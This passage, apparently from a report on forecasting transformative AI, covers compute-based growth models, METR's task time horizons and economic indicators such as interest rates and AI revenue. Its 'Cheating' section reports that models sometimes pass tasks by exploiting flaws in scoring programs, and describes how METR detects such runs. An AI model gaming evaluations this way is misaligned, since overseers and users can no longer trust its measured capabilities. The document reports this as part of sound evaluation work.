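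C also accounts for test-time compute, which Cotra's formula left out. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that can use 100 times the normal computation on a hard task counts as one trained with 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson allowed for a similar trade, which made his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier.

GATE's planner sets a budget at the start of each year. In the default simulation, it puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Some of this money buys chips, which cost more the faster the planner expands production, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. The rest pays for research into better algorithms, which improve every chip already installed, and better chip designs, which improve only new chips.

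Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world starts the year with 100 units of effective compute. Better algorithms add 50, new chips add 100, and 30 are lost as chips wear out or become obsolete, for a total of 220. If the largest training run scales in proportion, it grows by about a third of an order of magnitude. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can then automate about eight percentage points more of all tasks. The planner uses the remaining compute to run "digital workers" on those tasks, which raises output and the next year's budget.

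In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out. The economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3% a year while automation was under way. Even on conservative assumptions, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median parameters imply AGI in 2034, nine years before Davidson's median.

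Growth accelerates sharply well before full automation. It can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated, but exceeding 30% a year requires automating between 50% and 70% of tasks. These figures assume a ρ of −0.65, a slightly tighter bottleneck than Davidson's. Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerated greatly with much tighter bottlenecks.

Another run of the model combined three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

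### Where the models are weakest

GATE's investment figures are far above actual investment. Epoch's researchers compared the planner's $25 trillion with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which was then considered enormous. Adding the first two brakes cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times the real level. In the default simulation, the world economy also grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

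Epoch takes the mismatch as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but grants that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model assumes a planner who knows how much compute full automation needs, which real investors don't know. The 2034 date depends on the same model, and Epoch advises against treating GATE's outputs as precise predictions.

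The dates in both models also depend largely on two numbers that nobody has measured, the compute requirement and the gap. The compute requirement was already the most uncertain input in Cotra's method, and adding economics introduced the gap as a second very uncertain input. Davidson's range for the gap runs from a tenfold increase in compute to a hundred-millionfold one. The loop is easier to defend, because progress speeds up to some extent if AI does any useful research or earns any money that developers reinvest. The size of the speed-up is still an open question, but researchers can now try to measure it, whereas Davidson had to infer it from a formula.

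Physical work is another weak point. GATE treats software as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, even those like bricklaying that would also require robots. Davidson gives machines and equipment a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In what he calls wild guesses, he estimates that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold (fourfold in the full report) and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

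The supply of chips may be tighter than either model allows. GATE makes rapid expansion expensive but does not separately limit electricity or advanced chip manufacturing. Its paper also cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If the limit is 10³¹, better algorithms would have to supply the factor of 100,000 needed to reach Davidson's 10³⁶. Neither model includes the supply of training data, which may run short for work that depends on physical experiments.

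Davidson's model also leaves out the time firms take to adopt technology and the time workers need to change jobs. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than in businesses that face customers and regulators. After allowing for these and other omissions, he lengthened his personal forecast of takeoff by about 30% in general. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. His median stayed at three years, and he gave a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20.

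Other omissions make GATE's forecasts too conservative. It leaves out all technological progress outside AI, including any that AI might cause in medicine or materials. It also can't represent a scenario that some AI researchers expect, in which AI improves its own software very quickly while the rest of the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

Economists who start from existing evidence on productivity forecast much less growth than GATE does. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE at +30%, compared with +0.25% to +0.6% from economists at the OECD and +0.29% from a European Central Bank study. Most of the difference comes from what each forecast assumes AI will be able to do. GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, so its growth figures can't be evidence that this will happen. The pace of automation along the way is easier to check, but Epoch AI's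 *Epoch impact report 2025* describes calibrating GATE against real-world data as future work.

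## Extrapolating capability trends and task horizons

Some forecasters measure what models can already do and extend that trend, rather than estimating how much compute transformative AI would take. Their measurements capture every source of progress at once. If a company trains a model on better data or gives it a tool for running code, the model's test scores go up even if its training compute hasn't changed, and forecasters don't have to work out how much each improvement contributed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* took this approach in December 2025, on the grounds that benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the human brain about how much effective compute AGI would need.

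Most benchmarks are poor long-run records of AI capability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that test designers often pick questions that current models get wrong, and that models reach the top score on each new test faster than on the last. Scores on the tests GPT-2 could attempt in 2019 also share no unit with scores on the tests that challenge its successors. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, proposed the time a task takes a person as a common unit.

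### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version of the task set had 170. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of several files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours.

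METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and times them on tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations. For 21 tasks without human timings, they used researchers' estimates.

The models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, success means matching human performance. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

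p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. p is 80% at a shorter task length, h × 4^(−1/β).

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. They found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter. If o3's 80% horizon was five times shorter, it would be 22 minutes, and β would be about 0.86. The formula then gives o3 a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

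A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems would not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because those are separate pieces of work that many people could do at once.

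### From two seconds to a working week

The table below shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The GPT-2 and o3 figures come from Kwa and colleagues. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR. The rest come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
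| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Models had also become better at using tools and at logical reasoning.

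The estimated doubling time depends on which models and tasks are included. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, or about seven months, for the period since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using only models from 2024, they got 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems, it was about 70 days, though they suspected that people had underestimated how long the easier problems take.

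In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had more tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. METR now estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

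On 20 November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier series. OpenAI released Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6, and growth from 12 to 40 hours in that time means doubling about every four months.

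Forecasters disagree about why the pace picked up. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Companies started from a small base, so they could increase the compute they used for it very quickly. Once that compute takes up a sizeable share of their budgets, it can only grow as fast as the budgets do, so the commentary predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figures do not show this slowdown yet.

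Another possibility is that each doubling is a little easier than the last. The horizon doubled about every 7.1 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. These figures would fit a series in which each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before, but they would fit a single change of pace around 2023 or 2024 just as well. The two readings lead to very different forecasts.

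### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress from benchmark scores, without using human working times. It compares models that have taken different tests, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. This is a version of item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. METR's curve also draws on item response theory, but bases each task's difficulty on human working time instead of the models' results.

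The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks do, but its points have no everyday meaning. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Forecasters can extend that trend, but nobody knows what score would allow a company to replace its programmers. Some forecasters use the ECI to estimate how METR's horizons would grow, so they still depend on METR's tasks for the threshold.

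On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for calculating the index. According to its *Publications* page, it did so because a Bayesian model better justifies the uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The method gives each AI model a range of plausible scores with probabilities attached, so a forecaster can estimate how likely it is that a new model is really better than the old one. At 14 points a year, a three-point error equals about two and a half months of progress.

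Whether the trend appears to have steepened recently depends partly on whether unreleased models are counted. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. Scores on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Unreleased models contributed to that estimate. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Forecasters outside the companies may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

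### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and wants to know when models will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) or one working year (2,000 hours). A month is about 14 times longer than 12 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings. A year is about 167 times longer, which takes 7.4. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| 50% time horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
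| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by about 11 months and the second by about 22. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the seven-month column gives a slightly earlier date, because Opus 4.6 was ahead of their trend. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached only about five hours by February 2026.

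The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 5.3 hours makes both dates in that column about five months later, and starting from 66 hours makes them about ten months earlier. The high end now looks unlikely because it implies a one-month horizon in July 2026, whereas the November reports describe tasks of about a week.

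Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast dates further. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it takes another 2.3 doublings to reach the same length, or nine months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, makes a more careful version of the same calculation. It fits a line to the horizons of the leading models, then repeats the fit 10,000 times on resampled sets of models to get a range of dates. The range reflects the choice of models but not of tasks. The study also leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours, because METR considers those measurements unreliable, so the fit can't include the models that would best show whether the trend has changed.

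### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model begins with the same calculation and uses it to date the Automated Coder. Its authors then allow for three things that could bend the line:

- Companies may be unable to keep increasing their compute, staff and investment at the present rate, which would slow progress.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would make progress faster.
- Longer horizons may become easier to achieve as models improve, even without any help from AI in research.

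To include the first two, the authors need to know how much AI progress, not just how much time, each doubling takes. They use METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, then calculate when developers will reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months. Each order of magnitude then produces three doublings, so going from 12 to 2,000 hours takes about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or two and a half years. If effective compute grew by only half an order of magnitude a year, the same increase would take almost five years. A forecaster who extrapolated the horizon by calendar time alone would miss that delay.

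The authors justify the third adjustment by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, whereas an ordinary exponential always stays finite. They admit that this depends on how one interprets horizons, and readers can switch the model to an ordinary exponential.

METR's evidence is mixed on whether task horizons are growing faster than exponentially. In its 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. However, task horizons have grown faster than the old trend in models released since then, and METR's doubling time for recent years is shorter than its long-run doubling time.

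A simple calculation shows how much the shape of the curve matters. If the first doubling takes D months and each one after it takes a fraction r less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T = D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

T never exceeds D / r, however large n becomes. If D is four months and r is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, which is mid-2029 counting from February 2026. If r is 6%, this happens in 2031, and if r is zero, it never happens. No series of past measurements is precise enough to separate these cases reliably.

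The shape of the curve also affects how much the threshold matters. Raising the horizon required for an Automated Coder from one working year to ten delays its forecast arrival by 13 months if the doubling time stays at four months, but by only about five if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A forecaster who expects the curve to steepen can therefore be vague about the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. However, that narrow range depends on r, which is mostly a judgment about tasks far longer than any that models have done.

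The threshold is also a judgment, because METR's horizon applies to self-contained, clearly specified tasks, while an Automated Coder would have to take over all the programming at a company. Other fields give little guidance on where to set it, because METR found similar exponential growth in them but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

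The model's second stage begins with the Automated Coder, once coding is automated, and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Research taste is the ability to choose good research directions, select experiments and learn from them. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is at the start, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Takeoff is fastest when taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations, AI advances from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more compute arrives.

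The forecasters adjust the model's results by hand. With Lifland's settings, it gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. The group's previous model, from April 2025, had forecast full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. Most of the shift to later dates came from changing how the model represents AI's contribution to research, and relatively little came from new measurements.

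Measurements had more influence on the next revision. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut it to four months and Lifland to 4.5. At four months per doubling, a gap of 7.4 doublings closes about 11 months sooner than at 5.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of the shorter doubling time, his lower threshold, growing use of coding agents and other evidence. Lifland's median moved to mid-2030.

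### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its test contains tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could put a rough lower bound on the model's capability but not an upper bound. As a result, the confidence interval for a 12-hour estimate extended to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra adds that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the long ones take people.

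Adding longer tasks solved the problem only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The August 2026 version of the chart had no figures for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR added much longer tasks again in November, but people must attempt such tasks before METR knows how long they take, and a single attempt at a one-month task takes a month of skilled work.

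Errors in the level of the horizon don't necessarily distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues point out that a suite with unusually easy tasks inflates every model's horizon, so they trust the slope more than any single estimate. This argument is weaker when METR changes the suite or when only the newest models reach its upper end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes. A forecaster who extends the curve to month-long tasks assumes that there is no similar kink at longer durations.

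### Cheating

Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them.

Reviewers' decisions about cheating can change the estimate of a model's time horizon considerably. In an invented example, a model passes 10 of 20 runs on tasks that take people 16 hours, so its horizon is about 16 hours. Reviewers find that it cheated in three of the ten. If they count these as failures, its success rate falls to 35%, and the curve with β at 0.86 gives a horizon of about eight hours. If they discard the three runs, the horizon is between 10 and 11 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the difference between 16 and eight hours equals four months of progress.

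METR said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Cheating is harder to correct for on long tasks because METR has few of them, so each disputed run affects the results more.

### Reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low to show that models are reliable. He also disputes that Mythos "broke" the chart, because a test that is too easy to measure a model's 50% horizon can still measure its 80% or 95% horizon. He is right about the 80% horizon, because it falls among shorter tasks, which METR has more of. The 80% horizon is probably the better measure for models near the suite's upper limit, and the AI Futures Project already uses it for its threshold.

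Horizons at higher reliability are shorter and harder to measure. With β at 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 95% horizon of about half an hour. METR replies that measuring 99% reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the original study, so METR expects horizons at stricter thresholds to do the same. If it is right, demanding more reliability delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings but doesn't change the growth rate.

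*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons arises because a model has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. In that case, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth, so models must fail more short tasks than a constant risk implies. This fits the finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt.

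### Whose hours?

The human completion times are also a weak point. METR's contractors do each task without knowing the project, like a new hire. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. Measured in an experienced employee's hours, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could therefore be between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. Reaching 12 hours on that measure would take 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about nine to 17 months at the four-month pace.

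Another bias works in the opposite direction. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR averages only the successful times. If people who would have needed longest tended to give up, the recorded times are too short, and so are the horizons. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human sample is so small and unrepresentative, and the tasks so artificial, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His criticisms cast most doubt on the level of the horizon. They would undermine the trend only if the errors grew or shrank as tasks became longer. That is possible, because METR has the fewest human timings for the longest tasks.

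To test one way in which benchmark tasks are artificial, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. Data from inside companies suggest a wider gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, which implies a horizon of hours rather than a week.

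In its November update, METR began to test models on work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so horizons measured on checkable tasks may keep doubling while models improve more slowly at choosing which research to do. The second stage of the AI Futures Model depends on that skill.

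## Defining and forecasting transformative AI by economic results

Economic measures include work that benchmarks leave out because no program can score it. A company that buys AI for such work has to decide whether the result is worth the price, and they add up millions of these decisions. Economic measures are also harder to train for. A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on similar questions, but customers will eventually stop paying for a model that doesn't help them.

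Transformative AI is itself an economic concept, since Cotra defined it by a rate of growth. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) follows direct measures of economic impact because any transformation should eventually show up in them, though perhaps too late to be a useful warning.

Economic indicators disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Growth statistics show almost nothing unusual and interest rates show little, but AI companies' revenue is on a path to exceed the size of today's world economy within about five years.

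### Explosive growth

The world economy grew very slowly for most of history and then sped up. David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In a simplified version of his curve, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

g = a × Y^B

Here Y is world output, and a and B are positive constants. If B is 0.5, an economy that becomes four times as large grows twice as fast. Output on such a curve becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the present growth rate. Real output can't become infinite, so the date is best read as a sign that growth would speed up enormously before some limit stopped it. Roodman's full model includes random shocks, and its median date for output becoming infinite was 2047.

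That date does not fit recent growth. With B at 0.5 and growth at 3% a year, the formula puts the explosion 67 years away. An explosion in 2047 would have required the world economy to be growing at about 7% a year in 2020. A similar curve also failed for world population. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted it in 1960, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth started to slow by about 1970.

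A common explanation for both the speed-up and its end is that growth depends on how many people there are to have ideas. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, that AI could restore the loop. If software can do the work of researchers and other workers, extra output can pay for more computers, which supply more labour and more ideas.

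He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. He thought either explosive growth or continued steady growth was plausible this century.

Many economists expect much less. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which 64% of European economists expected AI to raise world growth to 4–6% over the next decade and 36% expected no change. Economists who expect less growth may still agree with Davidson about how quickly AI is improving. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

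### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what an economy heading for explosive growth should look like. He argues that the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily firms can replace workers and materials with information capital, meaning computers and software, in response to the objection that cheap computing need not matter much because nobody can eat electronic output.

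Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computing as computing becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose its price falls 10% relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing relative to labour, so its share of their costs rises. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 8% more, and its share falls. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it eventually accounts for nearly all costs if the elasticity stays above one. If the elasticity stays below one, slow-growing inputs such as labour limit economic growth however cheap computing becomes.

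Once labour no longer matters, output grows at

g = h + s × Y/K

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 10%, people invest a quarter of output, and output is a third of the value of capital. Growth starts at about 18%. Better technology keeps raising Y/K, so growth passes 30% after about nine years. Nordhaus leaves out the wear and tear of machines, which would slow this down.

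Reaching that state can take a long time. In Nordhaus's simulation, with capital improving by 10% a year, an elasticity of 1.25 and a fixed number of workers, growth goes "off the charts" only after about 70 years. In Davidson's later model, the best guess for how well one task makes up for another corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds, which is below Nordhaus's threshold. Growth still explodes because AI eventually does every task, so no human bottleneck remains.

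Nordhaus ran six tests on American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a monthly tracker based partly on them:

| What the test looks for | Result on data to about 2015 | Result in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Left out, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
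| A rising share of income going to owners of capital | Positive, but about 100 years from explosive growth | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Left out, because the ratio could move either way |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Strong evidence from one series, mild from two |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | Negative | Left out, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

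The productivity test uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. This growth was fastest in the 1950s and averaged only about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. To check whether statisticians were missing gains from digital technology, Nordhaus looked for unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use it, and found no broad acceleration.

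Nordhaus set the threshold for capital's share of income at 80%, because growth in his simulation passed 20% a year, his definition of a singularity, when the share passed that level. The American share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80% in about 85 years, around 2100. He warned that nobody understood why the share was rising, and that some of the increase may have come from housing or poor measurement.

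Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those goods took a slightly smaller share of budgets over time. This slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The Stanford tracker adds other series, including economic growth, interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The neutral indicators included output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, which come closest to the definition of transformative AI.

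The two results rated as strong evidence are less convincing than that rating suggests. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates what could have happened afterwards if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and counts a value in the top 5% of simulations as strong evidence. A series that was already rising before modern AI can therefore get this rating just by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising and continued to do so.

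### What interest rates imply

Growth statistics describe the past, but bond investors have a reason to look ahead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and may want to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save. In the simplest version of the theory,

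r = d + g / e

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption and e measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. The term d is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the risk of not living to see it. With d at 1% and e at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five points by itself.

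Investors who are unsure would push rates up much less. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to people who have become hundreds of times richer, or who are dead. If investors put the chance of such a world at p, the same theory implies that the yearly yield rises by roughly −ln(1 − p)/30. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points, but a 10% chance adds only about 0.35, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on bond markets. Interest rates can therefore be fair evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but they can't show that investors have dismissed it.

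In their original 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Three years later, the Stanford tracker counts the 10-year real rate as mild evidence and describes rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still being asked why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates.

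The historical evidence linking real interest rates to later growth is reasonable, but it includes no growth rates anywhere near 30%. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues found a similar relationship using surveys of forecasters in 89 countries.

Several things could break the link:

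- Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. If growth brings new products that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, they may value future money highly even when they are rich, and keep saving.
- People may care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. If everyone becomes richer together, nobody has less reason to save.
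- AI may make the future more uncertain, which encourages people to save as a precaution and lowers rates.
- Rates also respond to other forces. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe Federal Reserve policymakers debating how AI affects the long-run level of rates, while one governor argued that tariffs were pushing it down.

The first two exceptions apply only to growth, because a risk of extinction would raise rates either way. Inequality could also affect rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the people who are wealthiest when transformative AI arrives will control most of its labour. In its model, this substantially raises interest rates before the technology exists.

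*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested this directly and found that rates moved the other way. Long-term yields on American government bonds fell around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases that were good news about AI progress, judged by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier.

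The simplest theory implies that good news about AI led investors to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to see an extreme outcome as less likely. That is a strange response if they think AI will make everyone rich. Alternatively, Andrews and Farboodi suggest that AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or that faster growth may make government debt safer. Either would lower yields even if investors expected more growth.

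This result weakens the case for using interest rates as an indicator more than any of the theoretical exceptions do. Investors seem to react to AI, but if good news about it can lower yields, a low yield doesn't show that they expect little from it. Share prices are no easier to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction also lowers prices.

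### Extrapolating revenue

AI companies' revenue responds faster than economic growth and is easier to interpret than a bond yield. The simple extrapolation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, started from $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion requires a 5,000-fold increase, so

T = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6 years

which gives the end of 2031.

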